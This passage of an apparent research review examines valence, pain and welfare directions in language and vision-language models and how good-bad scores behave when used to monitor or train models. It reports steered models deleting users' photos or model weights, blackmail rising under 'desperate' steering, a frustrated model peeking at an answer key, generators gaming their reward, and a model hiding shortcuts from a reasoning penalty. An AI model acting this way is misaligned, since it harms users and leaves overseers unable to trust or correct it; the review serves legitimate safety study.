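The probe failed for the sadist, whose favourite tasks were harmful requests. It may have learned to lower its score for harm rather than dislike, because the two nearly always go together in the ordinary assistant. A probe trained on the villain's choices predicted the sadist's at 0.68, which fits this explanation but could also mean that similar characters share a representation of value.

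Steering had a modest effect. The researcher added the probe's direction at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other, using 300 pairs of tasks on which the model was already undecided. This shifted the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points, while random directions had almost no effect. Williams reports that in later work by Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), steering could make Gemma choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. However, removing the direction left Gemma's choices almost unchanged, so Gemma doesn't seem to depend on it. Steering also had no effect in the larger Qwen3.5-122B.

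The same design would work for pictures. Researchers could show a VLM the photograph of the man under the crate twice, prompting it to act first as an ordinary assistant and then as someone who enjoys accidents. A score for how dangerous the scene is should stay the same, while a score for how much the model likes the scene should rise.

### Success and failure without emotional words

Text about good and bad things is full of emotional associations, so Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, tried to find a good-bad axis without them. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to train the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct to move through a text-based maze. The maze contained three emoji with no obvious emotional meaning: a card index, a triangular ruler and a receipt. One brought a reward, one a penalty and one a very small penalty.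 Swapping the rewards between emoji gave similar results, so the effects came from the rewards and not the symbols.

Han and colleagues built one vector from moves that led to the reward and another from moves that led to the penalty, and the two pointed in nearly opposite directions. Some opposition is automatic because each vector is one group's average minus the average of everything else, so three equally distant groups would give a cosine of −0.5. But the vectors remained opposed when they subtracted only the near-neutral average, a method that would give +0.5 for three equally distant groups. This comparison, which Venkatesh's study of good and bad news lacked, supports a single axis with two ends.

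*Do bots feel bad?* reports that steering towards the penalty end of the axis also affected the model outside the maze. It made the model's language more negative, lowered its confidence in its answers, increased refusals and caused loops of self-correction ("Wait — no, that's not right"). The same vectors had these effects on the original model, which had never been trained on the maze, so the training must have used an axis that already existed.

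Han and colleagues call this a functional welfare axis and interpret it as an estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals. It is loosely related to emotional valence. The reward vector lay on the pleasant side of the main axis of emotion vectors and the penalty vector on the unpleasant side, but the cosine similarity between the two axes was only 0.12.

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) found a similar signal in Qwen3-8B with a different method. The paper used 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and learns only whether each attempt scored +1 or −1. Once the assistant has worked out the rule, its next paragraph first satisfies it at a particular word. The value axis is the average activation after that word minus the average before it. At the best layers, it distinguished activations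 before the word from those after it with an AUC above 0.95 on 25 new rules.

On competition mathematics problems, activations along the axis fell just before the model began to express doubt about its reasoning. Steering towards low value caused more backtracking, and steering towards high value caused less. Jiang and colleagues also included the control missing from Lu and colleagues' work on the Valence-Assent Axis. Steering towards high value made the model say "yes" more often when they asked whether its answer would be correct, but less often when they asked whether it would be incorrect, so the axis doesn't just represent "yes".

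Jiang and colleagues conclude that the value axis reflects the assistant's confidence in what it is doing, not how attractive a word is. They trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word in a list. After this training, the preferred word scored highest on the axis 36.2% of the time when the assistant gave each option as its answer, up from 21%. But raising the value of an option where it appeared in the user's list did not make the model choose it more often.

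A model that correctly warns the man under the crate succeeds at its task even though the scene is very bad. A monitor that used the value axis to score scenes could therefore rate the photograph as good.

### Pain as distinct from other bad states

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a signal specific to pain, which is narrower than a good-bad signal. They wrote sentences about physical pain, grief, humiliation, moral injury and repeated failure. The control sentences shared one feature with pain but weren't painful. They described fear, anger or disgust, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. In each of 25 open models, they subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average for pain, then removed the main directions of variation among the controls.

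On held-out natural-language sentences, the direction separated pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00. It worked about equally well in base models and models trained as assistants, and in models with 2 billion and 72 billion parameters. One control described injuries that the person explicitly could not feel. In every model, these sentences scored below the painful ones but above the other controls, so the direction responds partly to injury but mostly to felt pain.

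The controls included fear and other unpleasant states, so the subtraction removes much of what all bad things have in common. Finding a pain direction is therefore not evidence against a more general good-bad axis.

Tagliabue and colleagues next measured the pain direction during conversations. It responded when someone directed harm at the model, but not when a user described their own suffering. Directions for fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern. A photograph of an injured stranger resembles the user's suffering more than an attack on the model, so it might activate a direction for negative emotion but not a pain direction.

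They also steered Qwen2.5 models with the pain vector while the models chose between buttons. Unsteered models deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 0% to 5% of trials, but steered ones did so in 51% to 94%. Random vectors and a fear vector of the same length had much smaller effects. A sadness vector also led to harmful choices when the other button did nothing. When the other button made a harmless deletion, the sadness vector led to harmful choices much less often than the pain vector did. The 32-billion-parameter model still answered 69% of factual questions correctly while steered, so steering hadn't simply broken it.

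An animal in pain will often work for relief, but the steered models chose the harmful buttons even when these offered nothing in return. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the vector disrupts the avoidance of harm more than it motivates escape. The vector also makes words such as "guilt", "shame" and "worthless" more likely, so steering may instead lead the model to write as a character who thinks badly of itself and behaves accordingly.

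### Preferences with identical text

When steering changes what a model writes, the model may then just be reacting to its own words. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, designed an experiment to rule this out. They built a valence vector for each of seven open models from short passages about four positive states, such as serenity, and four negative ones, such as dread. Each model then "visited" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each. It wrote a few sentences about every visit, then chose which zone to continue in.

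The model wrote all the text without steering. Berg and Kaiser then had it process the finished text again, adding the valence vector only during the visits to one zone, and switched the vector off before the choice. A language model stores some results of its computation for earlier tokens in a cache, which later tokens consult through attention. The words were therefore identical in every condition, and only the cache differed. If $p_S$ and $p_U$ are the probabilities of choosing the steered and unsteered zones, the effect is

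$$\Delta m = \log\frac{p_S}{p_U}\bigg|_{\text{steered cache}} - \log\frac{p_S}{p_U}\bigg|_{\text{unsteered cache}}$$

In five of the seven models, positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone and negative steering made it less likely, in proportion to the steering strength. Steering along random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B showed no robust effect. In OLMo 2 32B, the effect was almost absent in the base model and appeared mainly when the developers trained the model on preferred and rejected answers.

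The effect was about the same size when the text described another person's visits to the zones. It also appeared when the model predicted what someone who had never been to either zone would choose. Berg and Kaiser infer that the model stores the valence as a property of the zone, not as a record of how it felt there.

That makes the result weaker evidence about the model's own likes, but more relevant to scenes. A hidden valence signal became associated with a place and changed a later decision. This is close to the causal test for a general good-bad direction, although all the material was text. A VLM version could add the vector at the image-token positions of one of two neutral photographs, then ask the model which place it would send someone to.

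### What the scores might measure instead

*Do bots feel bad?* examines three of these projects in depth: the work of Ren and colleagues, that of Han and colleagues, and the emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues, who had also found that such vectors could shift Claude's choices between activities. Williams sets aside whether models are conscious, and asks whether they have states that play the role of pleasure and displeasure. He accepts that each study found internal states that vary in strength, distinguish positive from negative and respond systematically to events. But several other kinds of state would do the same:

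- A *preference* makes the model choose one thing over another, without any state that works like pleasure. People in the grip of an addiction can strongly want something and enjoy it very little.
- A *value judgement* represents that something is good or bad. Someone can judge that 10,000 deaths are worse than 1,000 without feeling ten times worse.
- An *attributed emotion* is one that the model ascribes to someone, such as the terrified man on the building site, or to itself.
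- *Role-play* produces whatever a character would express. A helpful assistant sounds pleased when a user thanks it, and a model trained to write as one will too.

All four could produce high scores for kittens and low scores for jailbreak attempts. The question Ren and colleagues asked may even encourage role-play, because asking which experience made a model happier assumes that it can be happy. The tool for ending conversations has a similar problem. A model that has learned which topics are inappropriate might end conversations about them for that reason, and also say that they made it sad.

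Williams also argues that expected success, which the maze axis seems to track, differs from pleasure. A chess player can calmly notice that the game is going badly, and people often become more anxious as they get closer to a goal.

He therefore looks for more specific signs of valence and proposes a test for each.

1. Valence motivates "more of this" or "less of this", including actions aimed at the state itself, such as taking a painkiller. Researchers could give a model unlabelled buttons that raise or lower the activation along a proposed valence axis, and see which ones it learns to press.
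2. On many theories, valence is a common currency for comparing very different things. Researchers could steer along the axis after each move in a maze, with no other feedback, and test whether the model learns to seek the moves that they followed with positive steering.
3. A pleasure belongs to whoever has it. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and fictional characters, which counts against this. If steering a model towards a philosopher's character made abstract debate score higher, and steering it towards an estate agent's made it score lower, that would suggest role-play.
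4. In people and animals, moods affect how they interpret ambiguous things. Steering towards the negative end should make a model read an ambiguous picture, such as one that could show a fight or a game, more darkly.

In the existing evidence on these tests, the task-preference direction comes closest to a common currency, since it represents the value of different options and steering along it changes the model's choice. The direction also changes to match instructions such as "You hate cheese", which makes it look like a preference rather than a description but also suggests that it belongs to the role the model is playing.

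Berg and Kaiser ran something like the painkiller test on OLMo 2 32B by giving it tools to apply or remove an unexplained "adjustment" to its activations. The model regularly removed negative steering, but didn't tend to give itself positive steering. It removed negative steering more often when the steering was stronger, and significantly more often than it removed random directions. However, it had already written some text under the adjustment, so it may have been reacting to the negative tone of that text. Williams's version avoids this by not letting the model write anything between the change and the choice.

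### The reply from AI safety

The best reply to Williams is that the distinction may matter less for predicting what models do. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's functional welfare as the welfare-like behaviour that varies with the model's representation of how well it is doing relative to its goals. This definition makes no claim about consciousness or moral status. Steering Claude towards "desperate" made blackmail more common, though neither its goals nor the facts of the situation had changed. Its goals alone therefore cannot explain the increase.

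Jhaveri and colleagues propose three tests before anyone attributes such a state to a model:

1. Several different measures of the state should agree.
2. The state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it.
3. If fine-tuning is supposed to have changed the state, the fine-tuned model should still behave differently from the original when both receive the same conversation history.

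In these tests on Gemma 3 27B without steering, several indicators of frustration rose when the model's answers were repeatedly rejected. The model also broke rules more often. For example, the rate at which it looked at an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning the model on its own narrated solutions reduced the frustration and the rule-breaking, even when the histories were identical.

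Rejection also shows a model that its honest attempts aren't working, which could be reason enough to look at the answer key. The comparison with identical histories partly addresses this objection, since both versions of the model had the same information. But fine-tuning may have changed things other than frustration, such as how readily the model looks for shortcuts. Jhaveri and colleagues call their results preliminary and acknowledge that models' states are weaker without steering. In the pain-axis experiments, for instance, context that raised activation along the axis never led an unsteered model to choose the harmful option.

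A model that consistently played a frustrated assistant could pass all three tests. Jhaveri and colleagues can accept this, because a model that cheats while playing a frustrated character has still cheated. Williams agrees that role-played states could be just as dangerous, but says the two explanations lead to different predictions about when a model will misbehave and how to prevent it. Changing the character should remove the frustration if it belongs to the character. Otherwise, this might change only what the model says about its frustration, without changing how often it cheats.

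## Using a good-bad score to monitor or train a model

Developers can use a score for how good or bad a scene is to monitor a model, acting on the score without changing the model, or to train a model until its outputs score better. A score that is accurate enough for monitoring can still fail badly in training. The LAION aesthetic predictor is a useful example because people have used it both to select pictures and to train image generators.

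### From ratings to a filter

The predictor is a linear probe like those for evoked valence, but it is fitted to ratings of how much people like a picture. In December 2021, the developer RiversHaveWings (2021) described one in an online thread, a linear regression that predicts average ratings from CLIP's picture vectors. The ratings came from Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA), a collection of photographs from an online photography contest. The regression gave a direction in CLIP's space that could be used to make generated pictures more "aesthetic".

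LAION, a non-profit that compiles open datasets, released a larger version the next year. This version learned to predict ratings from 1 to 10 for the AVA photographs, AI-generated pictures and logos (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*). More complex networks had slightly lower errors, but Schuhmann chose a linear model because the developers thought its rankings looked best.

LAION then scored 2.37 billion pictures with English captions. About 600 million scored 5 or more, and Stable Diffusion's developers trained its first version on these. Only 625,000 pictures, about one in 3,800, scored 6.5 or more.

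The predictor measures appeal, not danger or wrongness, so a beautifully lit photograph of the man under the crate could score well. But valence probably affects the score too. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that AVA's voters judged each photograph against a contest theme and tended to give lower ratings in contests with unpleasant themes, such as fear. A model trained on those ratings may therefore give a picture a lower score because it is frightening.

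Taylor and colleagues also examined whose taste the predictor reproduces. It scored 208 of 214 pictures by the cityscape painter Edouard Cortès at 6.5 or higher, but only one of 762 by Picasso. Of 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, 177 reached that score, and none showed African, Islamic or Egyptian art. This may be partly because the predictor tends to score flat pictures higher than photographs of objects. In LAION's data, pictures whose captions mentioned women were more likely to score at least 6.5, and those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to.

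The training ratings help explain this. The AVA ratings came from members of an English-language photography site. For the AI-generated pictures, 50 volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings, and most pictures had only one rating, compared with about 100 for each OASIS picture.

### A score for one person's taste

Researchers can fit a separate score for each person instead of averaging people's tastes. In *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) did this with Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. They first used ridge regression to check whether the models' activations encode a photograph's overall quality and 11 attributes, such as lighting and colour harmony.

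At the best layers, predicted and actual overall quality had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.73, compared with 0.64 and 0.67 for two versions of DINOv3, an image model trained without language. Results for single attributes varied more, with a correlation of about 0.7 for vivid colour but below 0.2 for motion blur.

For personal taste, they kept the VLM fixed and fitted new weights for each person $u$:

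$$s_u(x) = w_u \cdot h(x) + b_u$$

The activations $h(x)$ are the same for everyone, and only $w_u$ and $b_u$ differ between people. The study sampled 200 people who had rated photographs and 200 who had rated artworks, fitted the weights on up to 100 ratings per person, and tested them on 50 other pictures. These simple models did substantially better than methods that relied on the VLM's written answers, including methods that gave the VLM examples of the person's ratings or fine-tuned it.

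A VLM's activations contain more information about what a particular person will like than its answers reflect. The score's weights still come from that person's ratings, so this doesn't show that the VLM has its own taste. Personal scores also suit some senses of "good" better than others. They make more sense for judging a painting, about which people can reasonably disagree, than for judging whether the strap above the man will hold, which doesn't depend on the viewer.

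### What a probe adds to asking the model

The simplest way to monitor scenes with a VLM is to ask it whether anyone in the picture is in danger. A probe is worth adding only if it improves on the VLM's answer. It can add little for average pleasantness, because VLMs' stated ratings already correlate with human averages at 0.84 to 0.89. A probe is more useful when the activations contain information that the answer leaves out, such as personal taste or the worker's distance from the excavator in Zhou's edited photographs.

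A probe also takes little compute. It needs one dot product with activations that the model computes anyway, whereas each token of a written answer takes billions of operations. The order of the answer options can't bias the probe, and its score doesn't depend on whether the model's written answer truthfully reflects what the model has detected.

But asking the model requires no labelled pictures, and the model can point to the torn strap for a person to check. Probes can also fail without warning when the kind of picture changes, as Zhou's did on ordinary site photographs. It makes sense to run the probe on every picture and ask the model, or a person, about the ones it flags.

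### False alarms when harm is rare

How well this works depends heavily on how rare the harm is. Suppose that one scene in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a probe detects 95% of dangerous scenes and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. In 100,000 scenes, we would expect:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous scenes | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 safe scenes | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 2%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of scenes is dangerous, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

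$$p(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

The same probe would look excellent on a test set with equal numbers of dangerous and safe scenes, because 95% of its alarms would be real. A high AUC, such as HiddenDetect's 0.997, doesn't rule out the problem either, because AUC doesn't depend on how common harm is. For half the alarms to be real in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

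A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. If the flagged scenes then go to a check with the same error rates, about 90 real alarms and 250 false ones remain, so 27% are real. The gain is smaller if both make the same mistakes, for instance by reacting to any picture with a worker and an excavator. False-alarm rates can also rise on new material. Some probes for harmful requests wrongly flagged about 30% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. At that rate, only about 0.3% of the alarms in this example would be real.

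A rate of 2% may be acceptable if each alarm triggers another automatic check, but not if it deletes a photograph or suspends an account. The harm may also be uneven, because a score that associates some groups of people with unpleasantness will flag pictures of them more often.

### A public search for high-scoring text

People may also try to fool a monitor. An independent researcher tested this with a "pro-human" direction in OLMo 3 32B, a language model without assistant training. The direction came from a linear probe trained on 135 pairs of responses, where one response in each pair was more considerate of people than the other. The researcher removed the parts of the direction that tracked length and sentiment, then invited the public to find short texts that moved the model's activations along it.

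Each submitted text $t$ went in front of 16 neutral prompts $p$. With $h$ as the activation at the last token and $v$ as the direction, the score was the average change in cosine similarity:

$$\text{score}(t) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{p}\Big[\cos\big(h(t + p),\, v\big) - \cos\big(h(p),\, v\big)\Big]$$

As a check, the researcher built an independent valence direction from other texts, and its cosine with the pro-human direction was about zero. This shows that removing sentiment worked, but not that models naturally represent human values separately from valence, because the researcher had already removed the overlap. A better check used six pairs of equally assertive sentences, such as confronting an issue while treating everyone with respect or while humiliating everyone. The pro-human direction ranked the kinder version higher in all six pairs.

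The public still found odd texts that scored well. For a while, strings of punctuation such as `.) {}` scored above phrases like "be kind and honest", though the top entry was a conventional instruction to regard human beings as infinitely valuable. The punctuation strings moved the activations for all 16 prompts in a similar way, partly along the direction, whereas the researcher had expected them to move the activations at random.

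The researcher then built matching directions in two Llama models and rescored some of the texts. Of the 30 texts with the highest scores in OLMo, only a third also moved both Llama models towards "pro-human". Of the 30 with the lowest scores, 80% moved both towards "anti-human". Extreme scores usually shrink when remeasured, but this affects both ends equally, so it doesn't explain the difference. In this small test, a low score was better evidence of hostile text than a high score was of kind text.

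### Rewarding an image generator

Training automates the search that the contestants did by hand, and changes the model as it goes. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) used the LAION predictor as a reward for Stable Diffusion. Their method, DDPO, generates pictures, scores them, and makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. The prompts named 45 common animals. As the scores rose, the generator switched from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings, probably because the raters had given their highest ratings mostly to artworks.

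Black and colleagues also used a VLM as the judge, rewarding the generator when LLaVA's description of a picture matched the prompt. This worked for prompts such as a dolphin riding a bike. For prompts that specified a number of animals, however, the generator learned to write the number in the picture, which led LLaVA to report the requested number. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". Black and colleagues knew of no general way to prevent such exploitation, so they chose by hand the last version of each model before its pictures deteriorated.

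Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, optimised the score more directly. Their method, DRaFT, calculates how to change each of the generator's trainable weights to raise the predictor's score, and it was more than 200 times faster than DDPO. The pictures improved at first, but with further training the generator began producing nearly the same high-scoring picture every time. Randomly switching off 95% of the predictor's inputs or units during training did not prevent this. Rewarding variety made the pictures more varied but lowered their aesthetic scores, and some became overly stylised.

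A later study reduced these problems without eliminating them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, introduced a method called DAV, which searches for a varied set of high-scoring pictures and trains the generator to reproduce the whole set. They measured diversity by how different the pictures looked from one another, and used ImageReward, a separate model of human preferences, to check whether the gains were real:

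| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Aesthetic score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with a penalty for moving away from the original model | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |

The figures for DDPO and DRaFT come from the last version before serious deterioration, so they don't show the worst that happened. Both methods' ImageReward results varied so much over three runs that the size of the drop is uncertain, but both clearly lost diversity. DAV also lost some. Its pictures averaged 8.04 on a scale where only one LAION picture in 3,800 reached 6.5, so the generator had moved far outside the range of ordinary pictures. ImageReward is also a learned score, and agreement between two learned scores doesn't guarantee that people would like the pictures.

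### Why optimisation breaks an accurate score

A score can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still be a poor target. Suppose that people's liking for a picture depends on its amount of painterly detail, $a$, and that they like some but not too much:

$$q(a) = 4a - a^{2}$$

Liking peaks at $a$ = 2. Suppose also that the rated pictures are spread evenly between $a$ = 0 and $a$ = 1. The best straight line through their ratings is $\hat{q}(a) = 3a + \tfrac{1}{6}$, and its predictions correlate with liking at 0.996. New pictures from the same range would give no hint of a problem. But a generator rewarded by $\hat{q}$ can leave that range:

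| Painterly detail | What people think | What the score predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.17 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.17 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 12.17 |

Training improves the pictures up to $a$ = 2. Beyond that, it makes them worse while the score keeps rising at the same rate. Real scores have thousands of dimensions, so a generator has many more ways to raise the score without making pictures that people like more. A similar search produced the noise images that models ranked above news of a cure for cancer.

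The generator's pictures became so similar for a reason this example doesn't show. The reward scores one picture at a time, so if one style scores 8.0 and another 7.9, a generator gets the highest average by using only the first, even though people would prefer a mixture.

As a precaution, developers can stop training early, penalise changes from the original model, or check the results with a score that played no part in training. Clark and colleagues trained on one preference score and tested on another, and found that scaling down the changes to the model after training worked better than stopping early or adding a penalty. All of these methods limit how far the model moves, but correcting the score itself requires new human ratings of the pictures that the generator has learned to produce.

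### Training on threatening pictures without a score

In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make VLMs safer without any score or safety labels. They hypothesized that a model shown many threatening pictures would become more cautious in general. They turned abstracts of AI safety papers into 700 ominous pictures and wrote 4,200 neutral questions and answers about them, such as what the picture showed or what the place was used for. They fine-tuned the language-model part of four VLMs on this data and tested how often harmful prompts with pictures succeeded. They compared this approach with VLGuard, an earlier method that trains on labelled safe and unsafe examples.

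| Model | Attacks that succeed: no defence | VLGuard | Threat pictures | Harmless questions refused: VLGuard | Threat pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.8% | 14.4% | 14.2% | 9.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.1% | 16.0% | 15.9% | 10.8% | 3.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 48.5% | 19.3% | 18.7% | 13.3% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.7% | 24.0% | 23.8% | 12.7% | 1.8% |

The threat pictures gave about the same protection as labelled examples, with far fewer refusals of harmless questions. The models also had no reward to exploit.

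It is less clear that seeing threats caused the improvement. The main experiments lack a control that uses the same training with pictures of gardens or kitchens. One of the three attack sets hides harmful instructions as text inside a picture, and a model trained on thousands of plain descriptions might describe such a picture instead of following the instructions. The training text may also have conveyed the threat, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers using the image generator's prompts, which included words like "ominous" and "menacing".

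Yang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside Qwen2.5-VL. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after training, including one they call a safety-oriented persona. Adding this feature to the original model made attacks succeed less often, and removing it from the trained model made them succeed more often. The words most closely associated with it include "warning", "harmful" and "refuse", so it may partly represent readiness to refuse. All the safety tests involved harmful requests, so they don't show whether the trained models are better at noticing a torn strap.

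### Training against the monitor

Developers might also be tempted to train a model against its own monitor, for example by penalising it whenever a harm probe on its activations raises an alarm. Training could reduce the penalty by changing the model's behaviour, or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects the same behaviour. This second outcome seems possible because new probes still worked on Llama's activations after Shah and colleagues removed their harm directions.

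Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) shows how this can happen with written reasoning. It describes a training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which could have looked like success, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

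This is only an analogy, since the penalty applied to text and not to a probe's output, and activations might be harder or easier to change. Still, the analogy is a good reason to keep at least one probe out of training. Developers could also fit a new probe after training. If it detects harm that the old one misses, the information has probably moved. Even a probe kept out of training loses some value if developers try many training runs and keep the one it scores best, because this also optimises for the probe's score.

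### Representing what people call good and being moved by it

Value learning means getting a model to acquire human values from data. Accurate scores help with part of this, because they show that a model's activations contain information about what people call good. They don't show whether that information affects the model's choices or, if it does, whether it steers them toward what people call good or away from it.

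The role-play experiment with Gemma 3 27B illustrates the difference between representing which requests are harmful and avoiding them. When Gemma played a sadist, it consistently favoured harmful requests, which it could hardly have done without representing which ones were harmful. More ratings or more varied pictures might make that representation more accurate, but this would only make the sadist better at finding harmful requests.

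Rewards can change what a model chooses, but the image generators show that a model may learn to raise its score without improving what the score was meant to measure. A VLM whose training rewarded warnings might warn the man under the crate, but also everyone on every building site. To find out whether the danger itself affects its choices, researchers would have to test it on unfamiliar scenes where a warning only sometimes helps and where the wrong choice would get a higher score under the training measure.
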